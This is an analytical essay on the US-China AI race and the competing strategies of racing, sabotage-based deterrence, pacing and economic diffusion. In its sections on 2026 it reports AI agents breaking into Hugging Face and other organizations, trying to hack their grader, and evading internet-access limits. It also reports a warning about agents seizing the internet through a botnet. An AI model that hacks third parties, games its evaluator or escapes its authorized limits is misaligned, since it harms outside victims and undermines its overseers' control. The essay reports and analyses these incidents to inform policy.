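Even governments that don't want a war could misjudge their chances of winning one. They can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, and tests of it are often inaccurate. Foreign spies may also be in a country's computer systems without its knowledge. Two rivals might therefore each believe they would win and be less willing to back down.

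A race could also lead governments to leave more military decisions to machines. If AI speeds up an attack, commanders have less time to respond, and automation begins to seem like the only way to keep up. Several nuclear powers have given assurances that people will control nuclear launches, but Rendall and colleagues are not sure that all of them would keep to this. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built "Dead Hand", a system meant to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. A weaker state that feared losing its deterrent might want something similar.

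AI might improve some decisions because it does not panic. It could also help countries monitor arms agreements and understand one another's intentions. But an adversary can trick today's AI systems with carefully designed inputs, and officials under pressure may trust a machine's advice too much. The danger would be greatest if a race led armed forces to use these systems before learning where they fail.

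These fears could lead to conflict over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which China claims as its territory. The more the American and Chinese governments believe that chips will decide who dominates the world, the harder it will be for either to compromise in a crisis over the island.

All these arguments about war depend on what governments believe, so a race could start one even if superintelligence turned out to be impossible.

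### The race as an argument against rules

Companies have long used competition with China to argue against particular laws. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes how this became a general principle, the "Regulation Sacrifice", which holds that every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any safety that rules could provide. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters of the ban said the United States would lose to China without it, but it did not become law.

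The article asks whether giving up rules would make the country safer. It disputes three assumptions.

One argument for racing is that speed produces a lasting lead. The article replies that the gap between American and Chinese models on performance tests shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. Permanently giving up safety rules to gain a few months is a bad trade. This reply is convincing for ordinary progress, but it won't persuade someone who expects an intelligence explosion, in which a few months could be decisive.

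**Rules slow innovation.** The article claims that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that environmental standards led to electric carmakers such as Tesla and BYD. The comparison with cars is weak, because pollution rules, together with large subsidies, created customers for a new product. Requiring companies to test AI before release may make customers trust it more, but it doesn't create a market in the same way.

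The article's strongest case is against the claim that fewer rules mean more security. Without safeguards, a powerful American model can help foreign governments spread propaganda and help small groups make biological weapons. These dangers do not depend on AGI, and being ahead of China does not reduce them.

In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, a law that made every American company keep a safety level of at least 0.9 would make the race among them safer. None could get far ahead of the others by being careless, and their order would depend almost entirely on skill. The country would lose its lead because of the law only if a foreign competitor, which the law does not bind, were close enough to overtake, so the argument against rules depends on such a competitor.

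Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. A test that delayed one American model by six weeks would use up about a fifth of that lead. If each delay also postponed work on the next model, the lead would be gone after five models. How much a rule would reduce the lead therefore depends on how long it takes to follow and whether companies can keep working in the meantime, neither of which can be determined from a general warning about China.

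### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy closely resembles how a leader behaves in the race model when all competitors know each other's capabilities, since such a leader is only as careful as its lead allows.

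Yet that summer both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work, without any agreement between them. In July a group of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite the case as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to pursue the rewards they receive in training. OpenAI said in August it had stopped part of its latest models' training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.

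Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had hacked into three organizations during badly configured tests. A month later it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

In September an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training. The company announced a pause that extended to all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model planned for release in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits.

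These pauses count against the claim that no company in a race can risk stopping. Each company gave up time while its rivals continued. But most of the pauses were partial or lasted only weeks, and neither company left the competition. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22.

The companies also had selfish reasons to stop. A company whose AI breaks into other people's computers may face lawsuits and investigations and lose customers. *Racing to the Precipice* leaves out such accidents, because in its model nothing goes wrong until someone has won. Small disasters during the race can make competitors more careful than the model predicts, as long as the disasters are visible and the company responsible faces consequences.

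All these pauses followed an accident or a failed test. Opponents of racing worry most about a loss of control, after which it might be too late to pause. A company would have to stop before anything had gone wrong, as Anthropic's old pledge required.

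## Racing, deterring, pacing or spreading: the strategies proposed

A government that takes the dangers of a race seriously must still decide how to deal with a rival that may not stop. Since 2024, researchers, former officials and the heads of AI companies have proposed four main strategies for the United States. It could race and use its lead to be careful. It could threaten to sabotage any country that tries to dominate the others. It could try to slow everyone down, or it could stop treating AGI as the goal and concentrate on using the AI it already has. People choose different strategies largely because they accept different steps of the argument for racing.

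### Racing, then spending the lead

In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for racing while taking its dangers seriously. He thought AI could be doing AI research by about 2027, and that the resulting intelligence explosion would be the most dangerous period, because nobody would yet know how to control systems far more capable than people. He argued that a lead of a year or two would give a country time to stop and check its work, unlike a lead of only a month or two. He thought the government would have to take charge of the project, and he wanted much tighter security so that China could not steal the crucial model just before the explosion. Once an American victory was clear, he argued, the United States could offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits.

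Dario Amodei proposed a milder version in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted an "entente", or coalition of democracies, to build powerful AI quickly and keep advanced chips away from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to become militarily superior and would share the benefits with any country that supported it. Its adversaries would become increasingly isolated until they were better off accepting the same bargain. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* makes a similar case, arguing that the democracies mainly need to avoid squandering their large lead in computing power.

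Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing by responding to each of the main arguments for it. They first grant that AGI could bring dominance, but later question that too.

Supporters of racing often say that safety research needs advanced models to study, so slowing down would delay the research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that researchers also need enough time with the models at each level of capability. If racing makes AI progress twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models, and to use it in their work, before a more capable one replaces it. Much safety research also tests whether a model is dangerous, which is of little use if the company developing it cannot stop without falling behind.

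A second argument for racing is that the winner would be safe once it had made its AI obedient. But four of the five catastrophic risks that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list do not require a disobedient AI:

- A small group could use AGI to seize power.
- A rival could start a war to prevent a country from getting AGI.
- Rapid changes could disrupt one part of society after another until the whole system broke down.
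- People could gradually hand over decisions to AI because those who refused would lose out to competitors.

Laws, treaties and new institutions would have to deal with much of this. They take time to develop, and faster AI research would not shorten that time much.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think dominance may depend on how far ahead the leader is. If AI improved in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might be able to overpower one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The follower could also steal the leader's model. Experts generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of computer security, where level 5 means keeping out the most capable governments. Reaching level 4 or 5 would take more than a few months of quick fixes. Aschenbrenner was just as worried about theft, which is why he emphasized security so much.

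These replies show that a race would carry more risk and bring less benefit than its supporters expect, but not that a country should hold back if its rival is certain to race. When Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise their payoff table to reflect the extra risks, two countries that both race get 1 each instead of 2, but a country that holds back while its rival races still gets 0. They say they are unsure what a country should do if its rival is going to race. Their conclusion therefore depends on two claims, that China is not certain to race and that American choices affect whether it does. Public evidence for the first claim is fairly good, but there is much less for the second.

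### Deterring a bid for dominance

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) rejects a race for a different reason, arguing that a state that saw another about to gain dominance through AI would sabotage the project. Its authors are Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who had told President Trump two months earlier that America must win the AI war. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction."

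A government could begin by spying on a rival's project. It could then secretly interfere with model training, move on to open cyberattacks against data centers and their power supply, and finally bomb the data centers. If both sides know this would happen, neither has much to gain from a bid for dominance.

This strategy assumes, as the case for racing does, that the project could bring dominance, because nobody would risk a war to stop one that offered none. Its great attraction is that it doesn't require trust or a treaty. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find it plausible that sabotage or a missile strike would stop the work at a data center almost immediately, and they include carefully designed deterrence among the alternatives to racing.

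Deterrence requires each side to know what the other is doing, which is difficult with AI. Suppose a country's intelligence agencies would notice 90 percent of real bids for dominance and wrongly raise the alarm over 5 percent of ordinary large AI projects. If one project in 50 is a real bid, only 27 percent of alarms would be correct, so a government that acted on every alarm would attack nearly three harmless projects for each dangerous one.

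Governments would also have to decide what they were trying to prevent. A nuclear test is an obvious event, but AI capability rises gradually. The share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude led rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months. A rival that promised to sabotage an intelligence explosion would have to decide whether to act at 26 percent, 50 percent or 90 percent. It might start a needless conflict by acting too early or lose the ability to act by waiting too long.

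Sabotage also tends to delay a project instead of ending it. Around 2010 the computer worm Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Iran replaced them and later installed many more. A country that relied on sabotage to stop a rival's AI would probably have to attack repeatedly, and each attack on a nuclear power would carry some risk of a much larger war.

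In reply to the charge that their strategy was dangerous, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang said that MAIM already described the position of the leading AI powers, whether or not anyone liked it, so governments should make it more stable. They recommended making clear which actions would bring which responses, building data centers far from cities, and letting countries inspect one another's projects.

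A threat of sabotage deters a rival only if the rival knows about it and believes it. The temptation to sabotage would exist without any official strategy, but that isn't enough to deter, and neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly adopted the policy. The proposal's recommendations would also change the strategy considerably. If the two governments agreed which projects were too dangerous and inspected each other's data centers to make sure, they would have something close to a treaty to slow down.

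### Pacing the frontier

In late July 2026, employees of the leading American AI companies published an open letter about the automation of AI research. They warned that AI might soon improve faster than people could understand or control it, and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical means and rules that countries would need to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the text with 1,224 signatures, and more people signed later.

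The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI development if it became necessary, but they did not ask for a slowdown at that point. People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous could all support this modest request. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, find three claims behind it: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be seriously dangerous, and being able to slow down is a good way to deal with the danger. They are not certain of any of these claims, but they think the United States should prepare in case all three are true.

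Amodei (2026) went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents also tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

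Amodei did not find the idea of a pause convincing in 2023, because he did not see what anyone would do with the extra time. He wrote that trying to solve the safety problems of advanced AI with the models of that period was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute the same argument to supporters of racing. Amodei still thinks the argument was right in 2023, but says the models of 2026 are capable enough to teach researchers a great deal. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

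His change of mind is smaller than it may appear:

| | Amodei in October 2024 | Amodei in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Democracies should build powerful AI quickly | Companies should slow the growth of capabilities |
| Lead over China | Gain a clear advantage | Keep the advantage and widen it |
| Chips | Keep them from adversaries | The same, with more action against smuggling and remote access |
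| China's role | Accept the democracies' bargain once isolated | Negotiate limits, starting with narrow ones |

Amodei had moved part of the way in January 2026, when he wrote that democracies should hurry to stay ahead of autocracies but be careful enough to avoid a catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. In November, he still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first. He therefore still feared a Chinese win, which is half of step 4, but he had come to see hurrying as more dangerous.

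The November essay also lists five principles for a law. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit outside evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace frontier AI development more generally. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and that this encourages others to race too. Amodei partly agrees, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but he argues that a leading company can pull its competitors toward safer practices. For example, when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, other companies become more interested in that practice.

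### How anyone could check

In the first step of Amodei's plan, each company would let a team of outsiders work in its offices with roughly the access of an employee. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, they would have desks, badges and company laptops. They could see how a company was training its models as well as test the finished product, so they might notice a broken promise months before the public could. Anthropic committed to this step alone and had begun working with such evaluators by November.

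The evaluators may not be independent. Bank examiners, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, work for the government, but the company would choose and pay an embedded evaluator. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to do this work. It also says that METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, has received money from Open Philanthropy, whose cofounder works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. These connections don't show that anyone has hidden a problem. Amodei wants a law, and one that had the government choose the evaluators would remove much of the doubt about their independence.

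Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, so they would need the government's permission.

Then the democracies would negotiate with China. Amodei suggests starting with a ban on using AI to help make biological weapons, followed by an agreement to test powerful models before release. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would come later, and a full pause would be the last and least likely step.

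Aditya Sinha finds the speed limit especially doubtful in *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, published in The New Indian Express. From the outside, a data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. Sinha points out that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but not underground, where they couldn't. The SALT agreements of the 1970s, to which Amodei compares his speed limit, covered missiles, which satellites can count.

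Inspectors would therefore need to see inside. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a short scientific briefing, explains that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models, and describes computing power as one of the most promising things to check instead. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check it. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights they were training, and the company would give inspectors a record of how it had trained the model. The inspectors could then repeat small parts of the training and see whether the results matched.

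A method like this could answer Sinha's point about recipes if the inspectors knew where all the chips were and China let them in. It would be less useful for enforcing a speed limit, because a company could use the same amount of computing to make small or large improvements. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who took part in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, argues that nobody can measure the frontier.

A fixed threshold may be more practical than a speed limit. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest that governments specify in advance how much automation of AI research would be seriously dangerous. A company that passed the threshold would have reasons to move people and chips from the riskiest research to safety work, or to spreading the AI it already had. The government would need a reliable measure of automation, and at present it would have to rely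 on the companies' own figures.

### Whether slowing down would lose the lead

Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but the average gap between American and Chinese models is only about seven months. If American companies lost a year of progress while Chinese companies continued at the same speed, China would take the lead.

Chinese companies might not continue at the same speed, though. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans. They train on the outputs of American models (distillation) and use methods that American companies have already shown to work. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy. On these figures, the United States could probably keep its lead through a delay of one year but not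 two.

How much of its lead a country loses by slowing down also depends on how it does so. Each step up in capability takes many times as much computing power as the last. If it takes ten times as much, a company that gave up half its computing power would fall back by only about three-tenths of a step. If companies instead kept developing models but held them back for six more months of safety testing, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to learn from them, and the gap might hardly change.

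This is the most useful answer to the fear that any slowdown would hand the lead to China. However, it assumes fairly ordinary progress. If AI is already speeding up its own development, giving up computing power would also slow the research that leads to later improvements, so the setback would grow over time. Holding back a finished model while using it for research internally would cause a much smaller setback, but it wouldn't slow an intelligence explosion.

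Amodei wants both to slow down and to widen the American lead, which could make an agreement with China harder to reach. But he argues that a wider lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual deal.

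Sinha makes a related objection using the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a follower may sprint ahead while the leader pauses. He says that in the model the sprinting ends when the follower becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. If so, sharing evidence of accidents with China might do more good than another round of export controls. Chip controls could still help by making the gap too wide for the follower to close during a pause.

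### How Trump and the industry answered

President Trump rejected the idea the day after Amodei's September essay appeared. "We're leading China in AI," he told reporters in Ireland, and said he wanted to keep it that way because whoever won AI would win. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) also quotes his claim that "negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen. The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because of China. However, Boston 25 News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* reports that he accepted the need for "some guardrails" and wanted to bring the industry's leaders together.

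Trump called the danger "a hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought rules that would bankrupt them if the government strongly enforced them, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. His former AI adviser David Sacks suspected that Anthropic wanted rules to protect itself from newer competitors. The same rules can hardly both bankrupt a company and protect it. Sacks's suspicion is more plausible, since large companies can afford the costs of regulation more easily than small ones. But Sinha notes that the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in March, which counts against Sacks's suspicion because a company would normally expect to influence a regulator that liked it.

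Sacks also told the companies to stop pretending that they needed permission to slow down. He said they already had a selfish reason to be careful, because they could face enormous lawsuits if their products caused a damaging cyberattack. Mark Zuckerberg responded similarly, implying that the whole industry did not need to slow down and pointing out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. According to Sinha, Zuckerberg and the heads of Nvidia and SpaceXAI had telephoned Trump in August to oppose a proposed self-regulatory body for the industry, which they said would entrench the three leading AI companies.

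Meta's delay, like the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic that year, shows that a company can slow down on its own for a while. But lawsuits come after the damage, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people. Customers may not punish every failure either, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face harmed a third party, not OpenAI's customers.

Some critics accept the danger but object to who would manage it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should police itself when Amodei's company is winning. Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei believes, a group of democracies is too narrow to govern them, and proposes a process at the United Nations. A larger group would have more legitimacy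 but would take longer to agree, and Amodei's most alarming forecast covers only the next 6 to 12 months.

### Spreading AI through the economy

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn of CSET reject the goal that the other strategies share. In *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, a September 2025 article in *Foreign Affairs*, they argued that by chasing superintelligence the United States was falling behind in the contest that mattered, putting AI to use. A month earlier, Eric Schmidt and his colleague Selina Xu had written in the *New York Times* that it was uncertain how soon anyone could build AGI. They worried that Silicon Valley's fixation on AGI was causing Americans to miss chances to use existing AI, while China concentrated on doing so.

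Schmidt had helped write *Superintelligence Strategy* five months earlier. The two positions are compatible if deterrence is a precaution against a sudden breakthrough and adoption is what the country should do in the meantime.

In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues from history that countries have risen much more by spreading general-purpose technologies widely than by inventing them first. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in much of chemistry, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this largely to American industry adopting machine tools and training large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers to use them. Japan led in several branches of electronics in the 1980s, but it never overtook the United States, which spread computers through more of its economy.

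Ding and Allan Dafoe have applied similar reasoning to military power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite their work as an example of the view that an advance in AI is unlikely to turn quickly into military dominance, because armed forces also need large numbers of weapons such as drones. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) responds to Amodei by asking why a small lead in AI models should outweigh manufacturing, energy, education, minerals and alliances. He also asks why, if AI did become powerful enough to outweigh all of these, the United States would still be able to control it.

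The main objection to the historical argument is that no earlier general-purpose technology could improve itself. Electricity could not design better generators or train electricians. Factories took decades to make good use of electricity, partly because people had to learn new skills. An AI that could do most office work might also do much of the work of putting it to use. If so, a country that led in building AI might also lead in using it.

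### How far the progress of 2026 changes this

The view that AGI was distant looked weaker in 2026 than it had in 2025. In 2026 Claude took over a growing share of Anthropic's research, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies warned that they might be close to automating the rest. Fist and colleagues write that AI is now better than people at many parts of software development and computer security. They estimate that its capabilities double every seven months in software and every five months in security, which is about 3.3-fold and 5.3-fold growth a year.

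Anyone who opposed a race because AGI was decades away therefore has a much weaker case than in 2025. Schmidt and Xu's case is weakened less, because they called the date uncertain rather than distant. Ding's argument is weakened least, since it concerns what a country does with a technology after it is invented. Fast progress in software and computer security, where a computer can check much of the work, also does not show that an AI could run a shipyard or that an army would know how to use one.

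A more serious problem with the recommendations is timing. A country that trains more engineers will see the benefit in perhaps ten years. That would help in a long rivalry, even if AGI arrived gradually, but it would do little for a country whose rival was about to set off an intelligence explosion. Spreading AI quickly also doesn't remove the need to control it, since the same models that help companies write software can help criminals attack those companies.

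The best response is to combine strategies, as Fist and colleagues do. They would prepare to slow the riskiest research, spread existing AI faster, and extend the American lead over China to allow more time and more leverage in negotiations. The first two fit together because chips that are not training a dangerous new model can serve customers instead. The third could recreate the problem in Amodei's plan, in which one side's attempt to gain time looks to the other side like an attempt to win.

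The strategies differ most clearly over the first two steps of the case for racing, and over whether hurrying is worth the danger:

| Strategy | 1. AI will improve itself very fast | 2. The first to get there dominates | 3. China is trying to be first | 4. A Chinese win is worse than hurrying | 5. The US should race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing (Aschenbrenner) | Yes | Yes | Yes, or it soon will be | Yes | Yes |
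| Racing (Amodei, 2024) | Partly, because the physical world slows it | Possibly, for a coalition | Assumed | Yes | Yes, with allies |
| Deterring (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang) | Possibly | Yes, unless rivals stop it | Any major power might | No | No |
| Pacing (the employees' letter) | A real risk | No position | No position | No position | No position |
| Pacing (Amodei, 2026) | Yes, it is starting | Partly | Assumed | Not at the current speed | No, but it should stay ahead |
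| Spreading (Horowitz and Kahn, Schmidt and Xu, Ding) | Doubtful or uncertain | No | No, it is trying to use AI widely | Rarely discussed | Only to adopt AI |
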